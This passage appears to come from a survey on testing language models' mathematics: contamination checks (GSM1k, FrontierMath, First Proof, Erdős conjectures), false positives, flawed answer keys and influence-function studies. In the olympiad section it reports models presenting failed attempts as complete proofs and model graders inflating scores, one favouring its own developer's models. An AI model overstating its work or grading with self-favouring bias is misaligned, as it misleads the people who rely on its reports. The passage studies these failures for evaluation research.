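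Random arithmetic questions are useful for testing a model on new problems, because hardly any of them can have appeared in its training text. Lewkowycz and colleagues showed the largest Minerva model five solved calculations, from 12 + 34 to 313091 × 27, and then asked it 500 random questions for each operation and number of digits. It got more than 80% of 10-digit additions right and more than 20% of 18-digit ones. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 10-digit numbers, roughly two billion times the number of tokens in Minerva's technical training text.

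The model had therefore learned a way of adding that works on numbers it has never seen, but not the exact method that schools teach. If it had made mistakes at the same rate on every digit, 80% accuracy on 10-digit numbers would imply about 98% accuracy per digit and 67% accuracy on 18-digit numbers. The reported accuracy at 18 digits is far lower, so each digit became harder to get right as the numbers grew longer. Wu and colleagues' RandomCalculation, described above, also generates calculations that nobody has written down before. Neither test shows whether a model can work out which calculation a problem needs.

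### Llemma on 32 SAT questions

Azerbayev and colleagues tested Llemma on the 32 mathematics questions without figures from the May 2023 SAT, the American college entrance exam. Llemma's added training text ends in April 2023, before the exam. Random guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Right answers out of 32 | Score | Score with a vote over 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8 | 25.0% | – |
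| Code Llama, 7 billion | 3 | 9.4% | – |
| Llemma, 7 billion | 17 | 53.1% | 78.1% |
| Code Llama, 34 billion | 13 | 40.6% | – |
| Llemma, 34 billion | 23 | 71.9% | 81.3% |

Each question is worth 3.1 points. The standard error of the larger Llemma's score is √(0.719 × 0.281/32), or 7.9 points. The range within two standard errors of its score is 56% to 88%.

The larger Llemma beat the Code Llama model it was built from by ten questions, or 31 points. The standard error of a gap between two such scores is about 12 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The small Code Llama is a poor baseline here, as it was on MMLU-STEM, but the small Llemma also beat Llama 2 by nine questions. The gap of six questions between the two Llemmas is 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to establish that the larger one was better.

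These results suggest that training on mathematical text improved the models' ability to solve school problems, rather than just supplying answers to published benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems, because exam boards keep question types similar from year to year so that scores stay comparable.

### GSM1k: a second GSM8K

To measure how much a model's score on an old benchmark depends on having trained on it, researchers need a new test that is equally hard. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, made one for GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes this new set, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems. In one of them, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the solver must work out that he needs a price of $44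 per share.

People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that number. Zhang and colleagues estimated the steps in a GSM8K problem by counting the calculator annotations in its solution. Other workers then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. Their answers were generally slightly larger than GSM8K's. Since larger numbers are harder for models, the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the two distributions of answers match more closely.

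They then checked the match in three ways:

- **Appearance.** Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems looked at sets of four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, and guessing would give 20%.
- **Difficulty for people.** Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, a difference well within chance.
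- **Difficulty for old models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which trained on text from before GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets. GPT-2 solved under 1% of either, so its result is almost worthless as a check.

If anything, GSM1k is slightly easier than GSM8K, in which case a drop in score would understate a model's advantage on GSM8K. Payments to workers totaled about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set.

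The researchers tested 63 models between April and July 2024. Their main prompt had five solved examples from GSM8K's training set, and the grading program took the last number in the output as the answer. They repeated the test with a second prompt that had eight examples from outside GSM8K and a different wording for the final answer. The table shows 12 of the models. A minus sign means the model did worse on the new problems.

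| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, instruction-trained | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium, long-context version | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-trained | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 | −0.8 |
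| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, after reinforcement learning | 18.7% | 21.7% | +3.1 | −6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 | −0.1 |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper, where the largest loss is 8 points. The gap between a model's scores on the two tests has a standard error of 1.6 points if the model scores around 80% and 2 points if it scores around 50%. If only gaps of about two standard errors or more are counted, which is the usual threshold, 17 of the 63 models did worse on the new problems and two did better. Chance alone would produce about three gaps of that size in total.

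Most of the individual models' gaps are too small to tell from chance, so Zhang and colleagues looked for losses that recur across a family of models, which are better evidence. All six of Microsoft's Phi models lost points, from 1.1 to 6.3. Nine of the ten models from the French company Mistral lost between 0.9 and 3.5 points, the exception being Mistral Large, its strongest. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and Code Llama families showed the same pattern more weakly. None of the GPT, Claude or Gemini models lost more than a point with the main prompt.

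The prompt affected scores nearly as much as the choice of problems. Phi-3-medium's loss of 4.4 points became a slight gain with the second prompt. DeepSeekMath solved only 18.7% of GSM8K with the first prompt, probably because the grading program could not read its answers. With the second, it solved 76.0% of the old problems and 69.6% of the new ones. Copied test questions are an unlikely cause of the drop on new problems, since DeepSeek had filtered its web pages for benchmark text, and practice on GSM8K-style problems during later training is more plausible. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with further mathematical training, lost over seven points with both prompts, the most consistent result in the table.

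### Did leaked questions cause the losses?

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Zhang and colleagues used this to test whether GSM8K had leaked. For each model, they computed the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test set:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to have a larger drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k. Each extra percentage point of that drop was associated with a rise of 0.012 in log-likelihood per character, which would make a 200-character question about 11 times as probable.

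The link is loose. The main analysis gives a rank correlation of 0.36, which would mean that the ordering by probability accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ordering by loss. The abstract calls the same number r², which would make it 36%. Most of the variation has some other source either way, and the exceptions suggest what it is:

- Mixtral 8x22B gave GSM8K the lowest probability of any model, and its own instruction-trained version gave it the highest. They lost about the same, 2.0 and 2.6 points.
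- Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points although it found GSM8K fairly improbable. Its developers used a model trained to judge the steps of solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this judge passed on the right chains of reasoning for GSM8K without the questions themselves.
- The Llemma models found GSM8K very probable but lost almost nothing. Azerbayev and colleagues had found only two GSM8K problems in their training text.

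Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, by collecting similar problems for training or by releasing whichever saved version scores best. GSM1k measures the combined effect of leaked questions and this tuning, so it can't distinguish leaked questions from heavy training on one kind of problem.

Even the models whose scores fell most solved many new problems. Phi-2 got half of GSM1k right, close to the result of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which is more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strongest models lost nothing. Their developers may have been more careful about leaks, or the models may solve such problems well enough that having seen the old ones makes no difference. They lean towards the second, because Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of only its largest model. The GSM-Symbolic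 results fit this explanation, since small Phi and Gemma models lost points when the numbers in the problems changed and GPT-4o did not. The evidence therefore suggests that smaller models' scores on school word problems are inflated by a few points.

A test of this kind is useful only for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025 at the latest, and they had to send its questions to companies' servers to test those companies' models.

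### Unpublished problems: FrontierMath and First Proof

Since 2025 the most demanding tests have used research mathematics, and the systems tested differ from Minerva in much more than their training text. Minerva was a base model that wrote at most 512 tokens per solution and had no tools. The leading systems of 2026 have had instruction training and reinforcement learning. They can run programs, consult papers and spend hours on one problem, and some combine several models. Their scores show whether systems built on language models can solve problems that have no published solution, but not how much technical text contributes or whether Minerva recalled any MATH answers.

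FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, contains several hundred problems that take experts hours or days. Most are unpublished, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training, just as they are unlikely to have seen a recent exam. Tier 4, the hardest part, is at research level and originally had 50 problems, two of them public samples and 48 for testing. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that, in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini did best, solving three problems (6.3%), and most leading models solved none.

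Later in 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Together, the runs solved eight different problems. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model in September 2026, reports a score of 98% and describes the tier as saturated. Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in 14 months.

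The early and late scores come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists corrections to two problems in January 2026. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit in June left 43 problems in the set. Removing a few faulty problems can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets tests whether it is recalling problems that OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those it does not, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. On the three easier tiers, OpenAI has every question but only some of the solutions. The model scored 52% on problems whose solutions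 OpenAI has and 42% on the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant. The check covers one model, and the samples are too small to rule out a moderate advantage from access.

Epoch AI lets models search the web during some Tier 4 runs. It considers this fair because the problems are not online and mathematicians look things up too. A high score on these runs therefore means that the system can use published results to reach an unpublished answer. Researchers need that ability, but it is not the same as solving problems without help.

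FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, while First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, requires proofs. First Proof's contributors took the problems from their own research and had already solved them, but had not published the solutions or posted them online. Nature described the second round, in June 2026, as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The best of four systems solved six or seven of the ten problems, depending on whether proofs with small flaws count.

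First Proof (2026) held its third round in October with ten new problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Five systems had 24 hours each and no human help. Thirty experts then graded the anonymous solutions, and wrong answers earned negative marks.

| System | Correct out of 10 | Cost | Solutions with adequate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a program that calls GPT-6 Astra many times | 9 | $1,888 | 7 |
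| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 | $36 | 4 |
| System built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download | 0 | about $2,000 | – |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. These scores can't measure progress from one round to the next, because a score of seven out of ten problems has a standard error of about 14 percentage points and the June problems may have been harder. The gap between scores of nine and zero in the same round is much too large to be due to chance.

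The solutions did not need to contain new ideas. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that systems in the second round were especially good at finding obscure references and repeatedly trying well-known techniques. In one case, a system completed an approach that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious. These methods go far beyond reciting an answer, but they still depend heavily on what the model has read.

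### Open problems

No training text can contain a full solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The benchmark FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed them or took them up from others. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who maintains an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 unsolved ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

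In the first run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on Tier 4, resolved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Those attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

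One of the first two resolved conjectures concerns the primes that divide at least one of the sums of pairs from n different whole numbers. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sums are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, so the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. In four attempts, it found what appear to be three distinct proofs, all short and elementary.

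Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* why this does not remove every form of contamination. When a solution is already in the literature, a model may reproduce it. More often, a solution combines or adapts known results and techniques. That can be good research, but experts may need a long time to judge how much of it is new. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and Bloom considers their solutions simple variations on well-known methods. Choosing famous problems that have resisted many attempts makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

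The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find a proof but fail to translate it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about points at unit distance, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep known theorem from first principles.

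Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records on its results page that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. None of the models tested so far can have learned these solutions in training, since the latest training cutoff among them is June 2026. For later models, Epoch AI can drop every conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and compare models on the rest. That would leave at most 51 for a model trained on text up to the end of October 2026.

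## Solutions and answer keys read by people

In MATH, GSM8K and FrontierMath, a program checks only the final answer. One MATH question asks how many of the integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva wrote that the first perfect cube in the list was 25³ = 15,625 and the last was 250³ = 15,625,000. It gave the base-10 logarithms of these numbers as 4 and 7, computed 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, and used the result as the number of cubes. It subtracted this from the 226 integers in the list and answered 222. The list does contain four cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer was marked correct despite the wrong reasoning.

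A program can't detect false positives, where flawed reasoning leads to the right answer, so someone has to read the working. Readers also find sound solutions that were marked wrong because the question or the answer key contained an error.

### How often Minerva was right for the wrong reasons

Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 random MATH questions, 20 from each difficulty level, and read the solutions that the 62-billion-parameter model wrote with greedy decoding. The false positive rate is the share of right answers with faulty working.

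| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The average gives less weight to the harder levels because Minerva solves fewer of those problems. With at most 20 solutions per level, the 30% figure has a standard error of at least 10 points.

Removing 8% of the right answers as false positives would lower Minerva's single-answer score from 27.6% to about 25%. PaLM scored 4.4% before its training on technical text, so false positives explain very little of the gain. The low false-positive rate is also evidence against Minerva having memorised only final answers, because it would then often have written nonsense before a correct one. This check would not detect memorised whole solutions, because their working would look sound.

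False positives matter more for pass@256, which counts a problem as solved if any of 256 samples has the right answer. Minerva solved about 2,000 test problems this way that it did not solve by majority vote. On 270 of them, only one sample had the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues read 25 of these solutions.

| What the reader found | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Right answer, but the question depends on a diagram that the model misread | 2 |
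| Right answer from a wrong method | 4 |
| Right approach with a minor mistake | 4 |
| Correct, with steps left unexplained | 4 |
| Correct | 11 |

They put the false positive rate in this group at roughly 30%, although the first three rows add up to 40%. They then combined it with the 8% rate for problems solved by majority vote:

43.4% × 0.92 + 41.1% × 0.70 = 68.7%

On this estimate, Minerva properly solved at least 68% of the problems, compared with the 84.5% the program counted. Lewkowycz and colleagues treat 68% as a minimum because an answer that appears once in 256 attempts is the most likely to be luck. With a rate of 40%, the same calculation gives 65%, the figure in the paper's appendix.

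Even 65% may be slightly too high, because one of the solutions classed as correct is wrong. Minerva had to evaluate sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). It replaced the first factor with 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the second with 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and multiplied them to get 0.09. The factors are actually about 0.805 and 0.112, but their product is also 0.09. Counting this solution as a false positive lowers the estimate to 63%. The sample of 25 adds an uncertainty of about four points.

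### What the smaller model got wrong

Lewkowycz and colleagues also read wrong answers. They compared the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter models on problems that only one of them got right and where each model's most common answer had at least 15% of its votes. The larger model was right on 201 of these problems and the smaller one on 15. The table classifies the smaller model's mistakes on those 201 problems.

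| Mistake | Problems |
|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 82 |
| Incorrect calculation | 70 |
| Misunderstood the question | 22 |
| Used a false fact | 16 |
| Gave an answer with hardly any working | 4 |
| Invented a mathematical object | 4 |
| Other | 3 |

In one problem, Jenny doubles the number of free throws she makes at each practice, and she makes 48 at the fifth. The task is to find the number she made at the first. The smaller model halved 48 once and answered 24, a reasoning error. The larger one wrote 48 = 2⁴ × n and found n = 3. The smaller model made a calculation error when evaluating 8 − 5x + 4x² at x = −2. It substituted correctly but then wrote 8 + 10 − 16 = 4 instead of 8 + 10 + 16 = 34.

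The line between the categories is blurry. Given √400 = √81 + √n, the smaller model wrote 400 = 81 + n. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this a calculation error, but the model had applied a false rule. Even if all 70 calculation errors were slips in arithmetic, a calculator would have fixed only about a third of the mistakes. The table covers 201 problems, all of which a larger model trained on the same text solved, so it shows mistakes the larger model avoided but not those it still made.

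### Lucky answers among many samples

Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025) studied whether false positives, meaning correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, disappear when a system samples many solutions and a trained judge model picks the best. They sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models. People read the chosen solutions to 100 problems from MATH-500, 90 from the AIME exams of 2022 to 2024 and 100 olympiad-level problems.

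More samples raised the scores given by both the program and the human readers, but the gap between them remained. The false positive rate rose with problem difficulty, as it had for Minerva. On AIME problems, it was higher for the general-purpose Llama models than for the Qwen models, which specialise in mathematics. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

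Two of the published examples show how a right answer can hide a gap:

- **Missing work.** On an AIME problem about pairs of subsets, the 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote seven headed steps that described what it would do, carried out none of them, and answered 245, which is correct.
- **Missing proof.** Another task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. A Qwen model assumed that the curve takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1, and got 17. That is the right answer, but the model never showed that no other curve gives more.

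The bare 245 could be memorised or a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time, and pure guessing would "solve" about 20 of the 90 AIME problems by pass@256. This helps explain the study's main result, that pass@256 was far ahead of the score from the judge's single choice when a program did the marking, but the lead was much smaller when people did it. Many of the extra problems that the program counted as solved had no sound solution, so even a perfect judge could not have chosen one.

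These rates can't be compared directly with Minerva's because Wang and colleagues counted a solution as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, while Lewkowycz and colleagues accepted some unexplained steps. The 2025 study also left out models trained to write long chains of thought, which were already the strongest at the time.

Reading solutions is slow, so Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. They built a set of 453 solutions that people had already judged. None of the models they tried, including GPT-4o, was good at finding false positives, which are solutions with the right answer but faulty working. Developers often build training data by keeping every solution with the right answer, so false positives get into that data too.

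### Olympiad proofs marked by experts

A proof has no final answer to match, so graders have to mark the working. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. Strong results on the AIME, where the best models by then matched top students, help American students qualify for the Olympiad.

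Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts, all former members of national olympiad teams or finalists for selection, marked the solutions. Two of them marked each solution independently, using a scheme that gave partial credit. The table shows six models' scores out of 42, as marked by the experts and by three language models that had the same scheme and a correct solution.

| Model | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
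|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The best model earned 30% of the marks, and seven of the 11 earned less than 5%. Only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks. Of the models that scored well, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the others could have seen solutions in training. Six problems are enough to separate the top four models from most of the rest, but not to rank the models within each group.

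The experts recorded the first serious fault in each solution. Most were logical, such as an unjustified step or a crucial claim left unproved as trivial. The models often checked a pattern on small numbers and then generalized it without proof, which works well when only the final number is graded. Their arithmetic was mostly correct, unlike that of Minerva's smaller model. They nearly always presented their attempts as complete proofs, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem.

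Problem 5 asks for every positive integer k that makes a certain expression a whole number for all n. Alibaba's QwQ correctly found that every even k works, but then tried to give a single number in the answer box and wrote 2. Reinforcement learning that rewards one boxed answer may have caused this error, as Petrov and colleagues argue.

Models also marked solutions poorly. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9. o4-mini came closest to the experts' marks but favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, its own developer.

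At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the contest's coordinators marked the solutions by the criteria they use for students. Google's systems had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit.

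Petrov and colleagues had not tested the model that Google used on the olympiad problems. Google had trained it further on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on approaching such problems. The olympiad coordinators confirmed its solutions but did not examine the system or how Google ran it.

OpenAI's model also earned 35 points that year (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). In July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), scored the full 42 points. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did, according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. The strongest systems had therefore overcome the weakness that the experts found in early 2025 within about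 16 months, at least on olympiad problems. Experts have since moved on to marking proofs of research problems, as in First Proof.

### Errors in the questions and keys

To look for faults in GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 randomly chosen questions to several leading models and read every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They removed 26 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answer to one more. These 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives 5% for GSM8K. The true share may be higher, because this method misses a flawed question if every model agrees with the key.

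In one of the flawed questions, ten stalls have 20 cows each, and Mr. Sylas divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The task is to find how many cows are in eight stalls. If there are twenty stalls, each gets two new cows and the answer is 176, but if there are ten, each gets four and the answer is 192. A model that picks the reading the question's writer did not intend is marked wrong, even if its reasoning is sound.

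Harder tests need expert checkers, and even these miss a lot. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. People then checked the problems, and the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

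| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Corrections and removals together affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. In Tier 4 they affected 19 of 50. If each of those 19 errors had made the expected answer wrong, a perfect solver could have scored only 62% on the old set, so the 98% that GPT-6 Astra reached in September would have been impossible.

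The company blog Digital Applied reports that scores rose on the corrected problems, with GPT-5.5 going from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and that the ranking of models stayed about the same. Corrections alone can hardly explain a jump that large. A score of 35% is about 17 of the 48 non-public problems. If the model had also been right on all 12 corrected ones, it would have had 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. Other changes in how the two tests were run probably contributed. Still, Tier 4 scores from before June 2026 are too low, and part of the later rise comes from repairing the test.

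### When a model agrees with a wrong key

A wrong key can also help to detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the key will repeat its mistake. This works only if the wrong answer is hard to reach in any other way. One question in SVAMP, another set of school word problems, says that you had 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies and 86 candies, and asks how many bags of cookies you have. The answer is 14, but the key gave 2. A model that answers 2 may have memorised the key, or it may simply have divided 28 by 14.

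The same caution applies to very high scores on GSM8K. If about 9% of the questions are flawed, a model that scores above 98% must match the answer key on most of the flawed ones. Leaked answers could explain this, but a model can also often guess what the writer meant, since nearly all the flawed questions that Vendrow and colleagues found were badly worded rather than wrongly answered in the key.

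FrontierMath gives a better test of memorisation because OpenAI has had many of the original solutions. A model that had memorised them would have lost marks wherever a correction changed the answer. Scores reportedly rose after the corrections, which is evidence against widespread memorisation of the old answers, although gains on some problems could have offset losses on others.

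## Studies of what happens inside the models

The tests described so far evaluate only what a model writes, and two models can write the same correct answer for different reasons. One model may answer 95 to 36 + 59 because it memorized the sum after seeing it many times in training, while another may calculate it. Testing on altered or new problems rules out some kinds of recall, but a model that solves them could still be using either a general method or many narrow tricks.

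For further evidence, some researchers trace an answer back to the training text that made it more likely. Others study a model's internal states, the lists of numbers its layers compute before it picks each token, and sometimes change those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Outsiders can't do either with Minerva because Google released neither the model nor its training data. The studies below used other models, most of them far smaller than the largest Minerva.

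### How often the numbers appear in the training text

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models calculate better with numbers they have seen more often. They used three open models, the largest being GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Like Minerva, all three are base models. They were trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs in the training text.

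The researchers asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was a common one below 100, and the second ran from 1 to 50. They subtracted GPT-J's accuracy on the rarest tenth of the first numbers from its accuracy on the most common tenth. For conversions between units of time, they counted how often the number appears within five words of the unit.

| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-J's accuracy | Gap between common and rare numbers |
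|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7% | 58.7 points |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 points |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

The gap for multiplication means that GPT-J answered at least 77.6% of questions correctly with the most common numbers and at most 22.4% with the rarest. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23, although the same procedure works for both.

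Razeghi and colleagues concluded that nobody can interpret a reasoning score without looking at the pretraining text, but they did not claim that a number's frequency in that text causes the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. Common numbers probably include round ones such as 10 and 20, which are easier to multiply by. Practice can also improve a real skill, as when people multiply by 12 more reliably than by 17. The gap for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, disappeared once GPT-J had enough examples to work out the task.

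How often numbers appear in the training data can't explain everything Minerva could do, since the largest model correctly added most pairs of random 10-digit numbers. But GPT-J's accuracy depended less on that frequency for addition than for multiplication, so Minerva's multiplication may have been more uneven.

### Which documents influence an answer

Counting numbers does not reveal which pages a model learned from. The direct way to find out would be to remove one document from the training text, train the model again and compare its answers, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

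I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters and f for the log-probability of its answer. L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, which measures how badly the model predicts that document. The gradients, marked ∇, give the rates at which f and L change with each parameter. H describes how the total training loss curves around the current parameters, and its inverse converts the gradient of L into an estimate of how more training on the document would change the parameters. A positive score means that more training on the document would make the answer more probable.

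Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, computed these scores for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million passages from the pretraining text, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. One factual question was about the height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions covered sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and simple equations, all types that the model solved at least 80% of the time.

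For the smaller model, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but to only two of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, they contained the answer to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. Passages that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, while most factual questions depended on different passages. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the 100 most influential passages included a method for calculating slopes. One of these methods was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁).

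Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models learned procedures from many documents and did not retrieve answers. But their sample covers only part of the pretraining text, and an answer missing from the sample can't have a high influence score. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found intermediate steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in less influential passages, but they found a complete answer for only one. For the questions on slopes and equations, they found three steps in total. The evidence that the models ignored available answers therefore comes mostly from single steps of arithmetic.

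The models might also have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. They also tested questions that looked like the reasoning ones but needed no reasoning, and these mostly did not share influential passages. Their method leaves out parts of the network and the later fine-tuning. Some of the overlap between questions also came from how solutions lay out their steps.

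The sources of the influential passages fit what the controlled comparisons suggest about Minerva's training text. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied ten times as many of the top passages as its share of the pretraining text would predict. It was similarly overrepresented among the passages that made the answers less probable, so the scores show that it was important but not that all of it helped. The questions were also much easier than those in MATH. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that a model may retrieve a solution that appears often enough in its training text, as the solution to a popular competition problem might.

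### Planning in a model trained on artificial problems

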